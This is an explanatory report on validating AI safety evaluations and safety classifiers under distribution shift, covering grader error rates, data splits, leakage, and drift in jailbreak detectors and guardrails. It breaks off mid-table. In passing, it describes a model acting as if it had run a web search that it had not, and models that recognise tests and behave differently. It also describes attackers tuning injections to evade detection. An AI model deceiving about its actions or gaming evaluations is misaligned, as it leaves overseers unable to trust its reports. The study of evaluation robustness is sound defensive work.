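# Validating AI safety evaluations under distribution shift and contested baselines

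## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to hold up on later data?

A safety evaluation estimates how often, or how badly, an AI system does something harmful. For a chatbot, testers usually write a few hundred requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for building a weapon, and send each one to the model. A second program then labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The testers report the share of harmful answers, say 3%, and the company that built the model may then announce that the model is safer than its predecessor and release it partly on that basis.

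The people who rely on the 3% care much less about those few hundred requests than about next month's users, attacks that nobody had invented when the testers drew up their list, and often a newer version of the model. All of these produce later data, meaning data that arise after the testers have fixed the procedure and so played no part in building it. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world.

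An evaluation can hold up on later data even if its result changes. If users turn to more dangerous requests, the share of harmful answers may rise from 3% to 6%, and an evaluation that detects the rise is working. The inference that people draw from the result has to remain valid. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a measurement from the claim based on it, and treats validity as a property of the claim. For example, a high score on mathematical olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences".

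### The parts of an evaluation

The chatbot test has seven parts, and any one of them can go wrong on later data while the other six stay sound. The requests are the items, and the model's answers are the responses. The grader is the program that labels the answers, which may be a small classifier or a large language model instructed to act as a judge. The metric turns the labels into a number, here the share of harmful answers. The reference standard is the set of labels, usually from human raters, that testers treat as correct and use to check the grader. The comparator is the predecessor, whose result testers compare with the new model's. The claim is that the new model is safer.

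Safety benchmarks go out of date. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a scoring rule that anyone can reuse. They found that 81% test only risks the designers had defined in advance, and 89% use fixed data. A fixed set of items cannot include a form of misuse that appears a year later. Developers may also accidentally train new models on the published items, and a low failure rate may then reflect memorized answers.

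An evaluation may test a different system from the one people use. Testers often reach a model through its programming interface, while the public uses it inside an app, perhaps with web search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that such differences in access change what the model produces, so a company that tests one route cannot assume that safety mechanisms work the same way on the other. The test budget can create a similar mismatch for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a cap on how much text an agent may process ties its score to one configuration. The people who deploy the agent may set no such cap.

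Graders lose accuracy when the text they grade changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audited graders across different attacks, models and topics, found that their accuracy often fell to near chance. A grader can also be consistent and still wrong. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors using only a text's surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known collection of judgements on chatbot answers. Agreement with human labels can therefore come partly from features unrelated to harm, and it will drop when style no longer correlates with content.

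The human labels are not a fixed standard either. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed a small sample of five safety benchmark developers, who described how hard it is to get raters to agree on safety concepts. Even labels that raters agree on can become outdated when a company rewrites its usage policy.

A metric can mislead even if every label is right. R-Judge is a benchmark in which models decide whether an agent's behaviour was safe. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe cases caught. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that a rule which always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid output. If a share *p* of the items is unsafe, that rule catches all of them and a share *p* of its verdicts are right, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A score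 of 0.690 therefore implies that about 53% of the items are unsafe. The same rule would score 0.18 on data with 10% unsafe items, so F1 scores from datasets with different shares of unsafe cases are not comparable.

Comparisons can also become outdated. "Safer than its predecessor" is no longer useful once customers are choosing between the new model and a competitor's. A claim about safety can also fail even when the scores and comparison behind it still hold. HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks, reports a single mean score that people commonly read as a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested whether a single tendency to decline harmful requests explains how models respond to HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks. Several underlying dimensions predicted unseen responses far better than one did. If responses do depend on several dimensions, two models with equal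 means may refuse different requests, and their scores may diverge as soon as the mix of requests changes.

### One grader, two prevalences

Most terms for a grader's errors come from one table. Suppose a grader reads 10,000 answers, and human raters consider 1,000 of them harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 900 true positives | 450 false positives | 1,350 |
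| Grader does not flag | 100 false negatives | 8,550 true negatives | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of harmful cases, here 10%. The "Harmful" column gives the sensitivity, the share of harmful cases the grader flags (900 of 1,000, or 0.90), and the false negative rate, the share it misses (0.10). The "Harmless" column gives the specificity, the share of harmless cases the grader does not flag (8,550 of 9,000, or 0.95), and the false positive rate, the share it wrongly flags (0.05). Precision, the share of flags that are right, comes from the top row (900 of 1,350, or 67%). That row includes cases from both columns, so precision depends on how many cases each column holds.

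Now let harmful answers become rarer, 100 in 10,000 instead of 1,000, and leave the grader exactly as it was. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. That makes 585 flags, 5.85% of all cases, and only 15% of them are right. The general rule, which González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, take from the law of total probability, is:

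flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

At 10% prevalence, the grader flags 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135 of cases, and at 1% it flags 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585. Harm fell tenfold, but the flagged share fell by a factor of only 2.3. If harm disappeared, the grader would still flag 5% of cases.

Real prevalences can be far lower than 1%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, put one form of deception by GPT-5.4 at about 35 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation: the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A grader with the error rates in the table would be right about once in every 160 flags at that prevalence. (OpenAI used its own graders; the calculation only shows the scale of the problem.)

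Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can use the formula in reverse to recover the true prevalence from the flagged share, but only if both figures still hold on the new data. Assuming that a quantity estimated on one dataset is the same on another is called a transport assumption. Medical statistics, where the terms sensitivity and specificity originate, treats this assumption as roughly safe. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls both figures generally stable for a given test. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* requires the same reference standard and similar settings and populations. AI safety testers can seldom count on either condition.

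### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which people validated an evaluation and the data to which they apply it. Whether a grader's error rates carry over depends on what has changed. Write *x* for the text that the grader reads and *y* for its correct label, harmful or harmless. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution *p(x, y)*, the probability of each combination of text and label. One can split that distribution in two equivalent ways:

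*p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)*

Here *p(x)* describes how often each text appears, and *p(y|x)* is the probability that a given text should be labeled "harmful". In the other split, *p(y)* is the prevalence of harmful texts, and *p(x|y)* describes what harmful and harmless texts each look like.

Label shift is a change in *p(y)* while *p(x|y)* stays fixed. Suppose a provider bans a group of abusive accounts and harmful conversations drop from 10% to 1% of traffic, but those that remain look like the old ones. The grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same because it applies the same rule to the same kinds of text, but its precision falls because harmful conversations are rarer.

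Covariate shift is a change in *p(x)* while *p(y|x)* stays fixed. For example, users might start to write in code words, but a coded request for a weapon is as harmful as a plain one. Suppose the grader catches 95% of plain harmful texts and 45% of coded ones. If 90% of harmful texts are plain, its overall sensitivity is 0.90. If only half are plain, its sensitivity falls to 0.70. The figure in the validation report is then wrong, even though the grader and the definition of harm haven't changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) makes the general point that covariate shift can hurt any classifier short of the theoretical optimum.

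With concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes, so *p(y|x)* changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that doctors labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might label COVID-19 afterwards. In content moderation, if an extremist group adopts a harmless phrase as a slogan, a post that raters rightly passed in spring can count as hate speech by autumn. If the posts look the same as before, the unlabelled data won't reveal the change.

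These definitions are harder to apply in practice. González and colleagues, who call label shift "prior probability shift", warn that the names vary from author to author. They also note that a change in prevalence is not always label shift, since what the harmful cases look like may change at the same time, and that it is hard to verify that *p(x|y)* is fixed. For example, when the provider bans abusers, those who remain may switch to code words in the same week.

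Safety evaluations face two causes of shift that most other fields do not. The first is that attackers study the defence and adapt to it. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested how often models recognise an injection, a hostile instruction hidden in material that an agent reads while it works. An attacker who knew which model it faced and chose its wording to suit lowered GPT-5.4's recognition rate by 19.6 percentage points, measured on runs that were not used to choose the wording. A rate measured against a fixed set of attacks therefore describes those attacks and may not hold for others, and publishing it gives the next attacker something to work around. The second cause is that the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so that the same request draws one response in testing and another in use.

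### Two disputes about the baseline

People who argue about an evaluation's "baseline" may be arguing about the reference standard or about the comparator, and it helps to know which.

A dispute about the reference standard is a dispute about which labels are correct. One panel of raters may find a frank answer about drug doses harmful while another finds it useful. Suppose a second panel reviews the 450 false positives in the table and judges 300 of them harmful. Prevalence rises from 10% to 13%, precision from 67% to 89%, and specificity from 0.95 to 0.98, although neither the model nor the grader has changed. The disagreement does not necessarily mean that either panel was careless. Where demographic groups systematically disagree about the harm in identical scenarios, Yu and colleagues treat the disagreement as "signal, not noise", because it shows whose values the labels encode.

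People who accept every label can still disagree about what a system should be compared with. Bhatti and Vaddina studied safety routers, which are programs that send each request to one of several models. Makers of these routers usually judge them against the best single model available, but the result can depend on how that model is picked. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this on pools of two models, with whole categories of request kept out of training, and used the same router, requests and labels for both comparisons. The router's harm rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of the single model that looked best on the test data. It was 0.7 points lower than that of the single model that looked best on the training data, which is the only choice available to someone deploying a system.

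Adding raters can narrow a dispute about labels, or at least show where the disagreement lies, but it doesn't help with a dispute about comparators, because the choice of comparator depends on what decision the number is supposed to inform.

### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome. Concurrent validity is the degree to which it agrees with another accepted measure taken at the same time. Published evidence is often closer to the concurrent kind. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, between AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Both measures score compliance with harmful requests, so they would be expected to agree, and neither measures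 what happened to people after the models were released.

A test of predictive validity needs a forecast, a later outcome, and a rule for comparing them that nobody changes afterwards. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart wrote in *Declare and Justify* that no track record of such forecasts existed for dangerous capabilities. Williams and colleagues have since provided one kind of record, for everyday misbehaviour. They finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the corresponding figures from real use.

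How accurate a forecast must be depends on the claim it supports. Someone choosing between two models only needs to rank them correctly, but someone estimating how many people will receive harmful answers needs the rate. The grader in the worked example would be adequate only for ranking, since its figures of 13.5% and 5.85% put the two situations in the right order but badly understate the difference between them.

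The later outcome is also usually measured with the same grader that produced the forecast. If that grader misses a certain kind of deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast and outcome will agree even though neither counts the harm. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as outputs of a fixed measuring procedure that may be imperfect. An independent reference standard for the later data would remove this doubt, but it would require new human labels on cases that may appear only a few dozen times in 100,000.

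## How should data be held back so that a test imitates later use?

Testers building an evaluation don't yet have the later data that would show whether it still works. They can set aside part of the data they do have, build the grader and choose its settings without looking at that part, and then score the grader on it. The score is informative about later use only if the held-back data differ from the rest in roughly the way that later data will, which depends on how the testers split the data. Much of the evidence on this comes from classifiers that screen requests for attacks, known as detectors or guardrails, and some of the most instructive comes from medicine.

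### Random splits and leakage

In a random split, testers shuffle their examples, build the grader on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits so that every example is tested once. Because of the shuffling, the two parts differ only by chance, so a random split doesn't imitate any shift in the data. Testers can use it to detect a grader that has memorised individual examples, but it gives an optimistic estimate of later performance.

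The estimate becomes even more optimistic if information about the test cases influences how the grader is built. Statisticians call this leakage, and near-duplicates are one cause. A jailbreak is often a fixed template with a harmful question pasted in, and a collection may contain the same template many times with different questions. Shuffling puts copies in both the training and test sets, so a grader can pass the test by recognising the template without having learned anything about other jailbreaks. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help, because the questions differ. Testers have to find all the variants of a template and keep them in the same set. Data preparation can also cause leakage. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the example of researchers rescaling their data using the whole dataset before splitting it, an error that can't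 be fixed later.

A grader can also learn to recognize which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets, totaling 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts, and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models as they read each prompt. He measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For one model, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

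Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier that could identify a prompt's dataset could often label the prompt correctly from that alone. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets with both kinds of prompt, so the one-sided datasets were not its only cause. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close it. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, though his result reflects poorly on the whole class of detectors.

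### Choosing thresholds and prompts

People also leak test data by using them to make choices. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of the instructions for a language-model judge, scores each version on the same 200 labelled answers and reports the best score. If every version is really 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average, and the extra five points are luck. Versions of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the bonus without removing it. (A comparator that someone picks on the test data gets the same kind of undeserved advantage.)

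The team should use nested selection. It first sets the test data aside, then splits the remaining data and uses this inner split to choose the prompt, the threshold and anything else that depends on seeing scores. It then scores the chosen setup once on the test data. The inner split should resemble the outer one. For example, if the test data come from a later month, the team should choose its threshold on the last month before that, because a threshold that suits shuffled data may be wrong a month later.

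A threshold can fail on new data even when the scores still rank prompts correctly. If every score in a new dataset is slightly higher, the malicious prompts may still rank above the harmless ones, and the AUC for that dataset will not change, but the old threshold will flag too many harmless prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that checks for this by fixing one threshold at a low false positive rate, removing duplicates across datasets, and then leaving out each dataset in turn to see whether the threshold transfers.

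### Splitting by time

In a split by time, testers build the grader on data up to a certain date and test it on later data. The test data then include whatever changed after that date, such as new attacks, new kinds of user or a different prevalence. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, studies that make claims about future performance should use at least a split by time. Computer security researchers have used this design to test malware detectors. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a detector called EMBER scored an F1 of 0.948 on samples from the months just after its training data ended, and 0.905 on samples about 18 months newer.

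To tell how much of a low score is due to decay, testers need a reference score on held-back data from the training period. *Drift Happens* (2026) gets one by holding back 30% of every time slice, including the slices used for training. Even with this reference, testers cannot tell from a drop alone what caused it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same change in recorded data can come from a change in the users or from a fault in the recording software, and that assuming the wrong cause biases the estimate of performance.

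The most detailed study of this kind for jailbreaks is *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). It uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023. The benign requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 jailbreaks came from online forums, and the researchers checked and relabelled them by hand. The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks. The site showed each jailbreak's popularity but not how often people used it, so the researchers simulated use by drawing ten jailbreaks at random for each day. They chose about half in proportion to net votes, to imitate novices who copy popular jailbreaks, and half in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends.

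They then trained a detector on the first month, using a small language model, and left it unchanged. The detector's false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

Piet and colleagues also tried to keep the detector current. Each week the existing detector labelled that week's requests, and they trained a new one on all the data so far, treating these labels as correct. No human labelled anything after the first month. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the detectors caught these shares of jailbreaks:

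| Training | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 99.7% |

Training a detector on its own labels risks reinforcing its mistakes. Piet and colleagues attribute their detector's good result to slow drift, because each week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly. The method also needed enough hand-labelled data at the start. When they labelled only one week of data by hand instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained.

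How much do these figures say about a detector in use today? The direction of the result is credible, but there are several reasons not to rely on its size:

- The data are from 2023 and cover only single messages, written by people, that work with any harmful question. Attacks that unfold over several messages may change at a different speed.
- The timing of most attacks comes from votes. Each jailbreak enters the data on the day its net votes peaked, even if people had used it for weeks before.
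- Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given text never changes, which rules out concept shift, and that attackers do not adapt to the detector.
- Nearly all the jailbreaks come from different sources than the benign requests. Fomin's result suggests that a detector could score well partly by recognising the source.
- About 17% of the requests are jailbreaks, far more than a provider would see. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector that caught 99.7% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be right in only about half of its flags.

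*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls the last problem spatial bias, meaning that the test data have a ratio of malicious to benign cases that no real deployment has.

Language models add a further difficulty, because a split by time controls only the data that testers use for training, and the model's pretraining data may overlap with the test set. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological experiments, puts experiments published before 2021 in its training set and those published after 2021 in its test set. It also has a second test set of 19 experiments published after September 2025, because a language model's pretraining data probably included much of the older literature. JailbreaksOverTime may have the same problem. Piet and colleagues built their detector on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so the pretraining data may have included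 some of the 2023 jailbreaks. If so, the true decay was probably worse than the measured decay.

### Holding out whole groups

A split by time tests a detector on new kinds of attack only if some appear in the test months. Testers can ensure that the test includes new kinds by leaving a whole group of attacks out of the training data. Piet and colleagues did this with two families of attack, both generated by automated search and absent from their dataset. Among prompts that drew a harmful response from the target model, their self-updating detector caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other, a weakness that could not be seen from the 99.7% alone.

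Which groups to hold out depends on what is likely to be new in later use. Holding out attack families imitates the invention of a new technique, and holding out harm categories imitates a request on a subject the developers had not considered. For a grader that reads models' answers, the relevant group is often the model that wrote them. The grader may have learned how certain models phrase a refusal, and testers can check this by holding out all of one model's answers and testing the grader on them. None of these designs reproduces slow change within a known group or a change in how common each group is. They also depend on how testers define the groups, since two attack "families" may share most of their wording.

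Groups matter for the statistics as well. A confidence interval that treats every row as independent will be far too narrow if the rows come in clusters. For clusters of equal size, survey statisticians use this approximation:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of rows, *m* is the number of rows per group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. The effective sample size is *n* when *ρ* is 0, because the rows are independent, and falls to the number of groups when *ρ* is 1, because every row in a group gives the same result.

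The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat come from only 76 distinct templates, an average of about 39 rows each. If *ρ* were 0.5, those 3,000 rows would carry about as much information as 148 independent ones. Another 3,000 rows from the same templates would barely increase the effective sample, while 76 new templates would double it. Piet and colleagues report intervals for their main comparison, such as 99.7% plus or minus 0.06 points, which they obtained by repeating the training with ten random seeds. Those intervals measure how much the result varies between training runs and leave out the uncertainty about templates that nobody has written yet.

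### Validation at another site

In external validation, testers evaluate a finished system at a place that contributed nothing to its development, which can expose differences that nobody thought to hold out. A well-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

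*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. At the threshold the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

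The two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis as well as different hospitals. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, explains that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies, and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore mixes the effects of a change of hospital and a change of reference standard. Scoring the Michigan patients under both definitions would separate the two.

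Epic's definition also made leakage more likely. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so the model could predict sepsis partly from their suspicion.

Later studies showed that the model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

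In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using data from after each system had switched it on. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites of its own. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

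Even with this much better result, a fifth hospital cannot know what to expect. The AUC differed by ten points between health systems, although each system had so many patients that its own 95% interval extended only about one point either side. If we treat the four as a random sample of health systems, a rough 95% prediction interval for the next one's AUC runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Adding another 200,000 patients from the same four would hardly narrow it. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

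The unit of analysis also made a large difference. At Emory the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 0.76 when they counted every score during the stay. Designers of safety evaluations have a similar choice between scoring whole conversations and single messages.

External validation is weaker than held-back historical data in one respect, because a system already in use can influence the labels. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. A content filter can create a similar problem if human reviewers mostly see what the filter has flagged.

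Testers can hold out one condition at a time before combining them, as in a study of smartphone navigation in mines. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise locations in an old silver mine from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. A random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on an unfamiliar phone, and by 0.41 compared with a test on an unfamiliar person. This was partly due to leakage, because the random split put overlapping stretches of the same recording in both the training and test data. After 34 months, they retested the unchanged models with a newer phone and a person whose recordings had not been used in training. In 95% of 299 repeated trainings, precision on the locations still accessible was at least 0.39, which is 16.5 times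 chance. That figure varied by 0.08 either way depending on which locations the test included, several times more than it varied between training runs.

### A frozen procedure on data that did not yet exist

The strongest design is to fix the whole procedure, wait, and score it on the data that arrive afterward. Because those data do not exist when the procedure is fixed, nobody can have tuned a grader to them and no language model can have trained on them. The test also includes the shift that actually occurred, along with any reaction by attackers to the grader. It does not cover anything that happens after the waiting period, and a company about to release a model may not have time to wait. A developer can use this design by freezing its forecasts before a release and scoring them afterward.

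Testers need to freeze more than the test items and the grader. The threshold, the metric, the rule for excluding cases and the exact version of the model all affect the result, and so do settings that testers seldom record. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines one of these, the current date that many developers include in a model's hidden instructions. Up to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks failed when the date was changed to another plausible one, but such changes had no significant effect on how often models refused safe requests. The results differ because the jailbreaks had been selected for working under the original date. A team that reruns a stored set of attacks a month later, with the date updated automatically, may therefore see a false improvement in safety.

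*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail, a type of safety classifier, on data that arose after its release. The security company Sangfor put the guardrail into use on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, staff identified threats that were getting past it, and the researchers built test sets for six of them, mainly from real customer traffic. The original guardrail's F1 ranged from 21.6 to 84.1 out of 100 on these six sets, compared with 77.0 to 93.7 on six general safety benchmarks.

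Sangfor also updated the guardrail after each threat, so the results show how well it coped with each one just before it was trained to do so:

| Threat, in order of appearance | Original guardrail | Last version before the update for this threat | After that update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
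| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates for earlier threats raised the score on the next threat by only about seven points on average over the last five rows. Scores in the final column are high partly because Sangfor's rule was to release an update only if it scored at least 95 on the new threat. The F1 scores also don't show whether the guardrail missed attacks or blocked harmless requests. On the second jailbreak technique, the original version scored 84.1 and caught 97% of the attacks, but it also blocked 67% of harmless requests.

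The study shows that a guardrail with good results on general benchmarks could still do very poorly on particular threats within three months. Its figures do not estimate how fast guardrails decay on average, which would require a random sample of later traffic. Ming and colleagues chose the six threats from among those that had slipped through, which guarantees low scores. Several of the researchers also work for the company that sells the product. Three of the threats are categories of content that the guardrail's training had not covered, so low scores on them may reflect a new rule about what is harmful as much as a failure to recognise content that the old rules already banned.

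### What testers should report

Readers can judge a data split only if the paper describes it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a medical prediction model. It classifies random splits and cross-validation as internal validation, because the data come from the population used to build the model. It defines evaluation data as data not used for training, tuning or model selection, and no patient may appear in both the evaluation data and the data used for those steps.

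Several of their requirements also apply to safety evaluations. Researchers should report, separately for development and evaluation, the start and end dates of data collection, the number and location of the sites, and the reasons for the sample size. They should explain how they chose any threshold. They should define the outcome and report every difference between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, inputs and outcome. For the first Epic model, this would have put the two definitions of sepsis side by side. If the data come from several hospitals, researchers should say how they handled variation in performance between them. For a jailbreak detector, the equivalent is a separate result for each attack family or source dataset. Researchers should also say where readers can find the study protocol, or state that none exists, because without one an outsider cannot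 tell whether they chose a threshold before or after seeing the results.

Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as a guide to reporting, not a measure of quality, so a researcher who uses nothing better than a random split can still satisfy every item. Because the checklist covers prediction models in general, a team testing language models would need to add items such as the cutoff date of the underlying model's pretraining data, the full hidden instructions, and the number of distinct templates used to generate the rows.

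## What can be learned from later data with few labels or none?

Once an evaluation is in use, new data arrive every day, nearly all without labels. A provider may log a million conversations a week and pay people to review a few hundred. To check whether an old failure rate still holds, the provider can use the unlabelled conversations, which reveal only some kinds of change, or choose carefully which conversations people review.

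### Reweighting old results

Suppose a team tested a model on 900 ordinary questions and 100 agentic requests, which ask the model to carry out a task with software tools. It failed on 9 of the ordinary questions (1%) and 10 of the agentic requests (10%), so its overall failure rate was 1.9%. Half of all requests in the logs are now agentic. Nobody has labelled the new responses, but if the model still fails on each type of request as often as before, its overall failure rate is now half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%.

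Importance weighting extends this calculation to inputs that don't fall into neat types. Let *p*_old(*x*) be the probability of request *x* in the test data, *p*_new(*x*) its probability in later traffic, and *L*(*x*) the loss on that request, here the chance that the model fails. The later failure rate, which statisticians call the target risk, is a sum over all possible requests:

target risk = Σ *p*_new(*x*) *L*(*x*)

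Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*_old(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

target risk = Σ *p*_old(*x*) *w*(*x*) *L*(*x*), where *w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

The second sum is an average over the old data, so the team can estimate it from results it already has by multiplying each one by its weight *w*(*x*). (For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals and *w*(*x*) becomes a ratio of densities.) In the example, an ordinary question has a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and an agentic request has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 9 ordinary failures count as 5 and the 10 agentic failures as 50, for a total of 55 in 1,000, or 5.5% again.

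The new estimate depends mostly on 100 requests, so it is less precise than a test of 1,000 requests would normally be. The usual measure of this loss is also called the effective sample size, although the formula differs from the one for clustered rows:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. That is too high, because the formula assumes that all results are equally variable, and the agentic results, which have the large weights, vary more. A direct calculation gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, about the same as for 230 unweighted requests, and a 95% interval from roughly 2.5% to 8.5%.

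Testers can't look up *p*_old(*x*) or *p*_new(*x*) for free text, so they often train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a request a probability *s* of being new, the estimated weight is *s*/(1 − *s*). A request with *s* = 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so a handful of such requests can dominate the estimate. This could easily happen, since Fomin's classifier could nearly always identify a prompt's source dataset. Testers can cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the old failure rate.

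Importance weighting fails for types of request that are absent from the test set, because *p*_old(*x*) is zero and there are no old results to reweight. Suppose voice requests, which the team never tested, make up 10% of later traffic, and the remaining 90% is split evenly between the two familiar types. The formula gives an overall failure rate of 4.95%, as if voice requests never failed. Many teams rescale their weights to average 1, which gives 5.5%, as if voice requests failed as often as the rest. Without further assumptions, the team can conclude only that the overall failure rate is between about 5%, if no voice request fails, and 15%, if all of them do.

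The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that a request with a given description fails as often as it did before. Leest and colleagues show what happens when this assumption is wrong. They used a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, and estimated its F1 on changed data without using the new labels. In one scenario, the data contained more customers who rarely used the service. In another, a simulated software fault recorded the activity of half the customers as zero. They compared importance weighting with assuming that F1 had not changed, and with optimal transport, which pairs each new record with an old one and reuses the old label. The table gives the average error of each F1 estimate.

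| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
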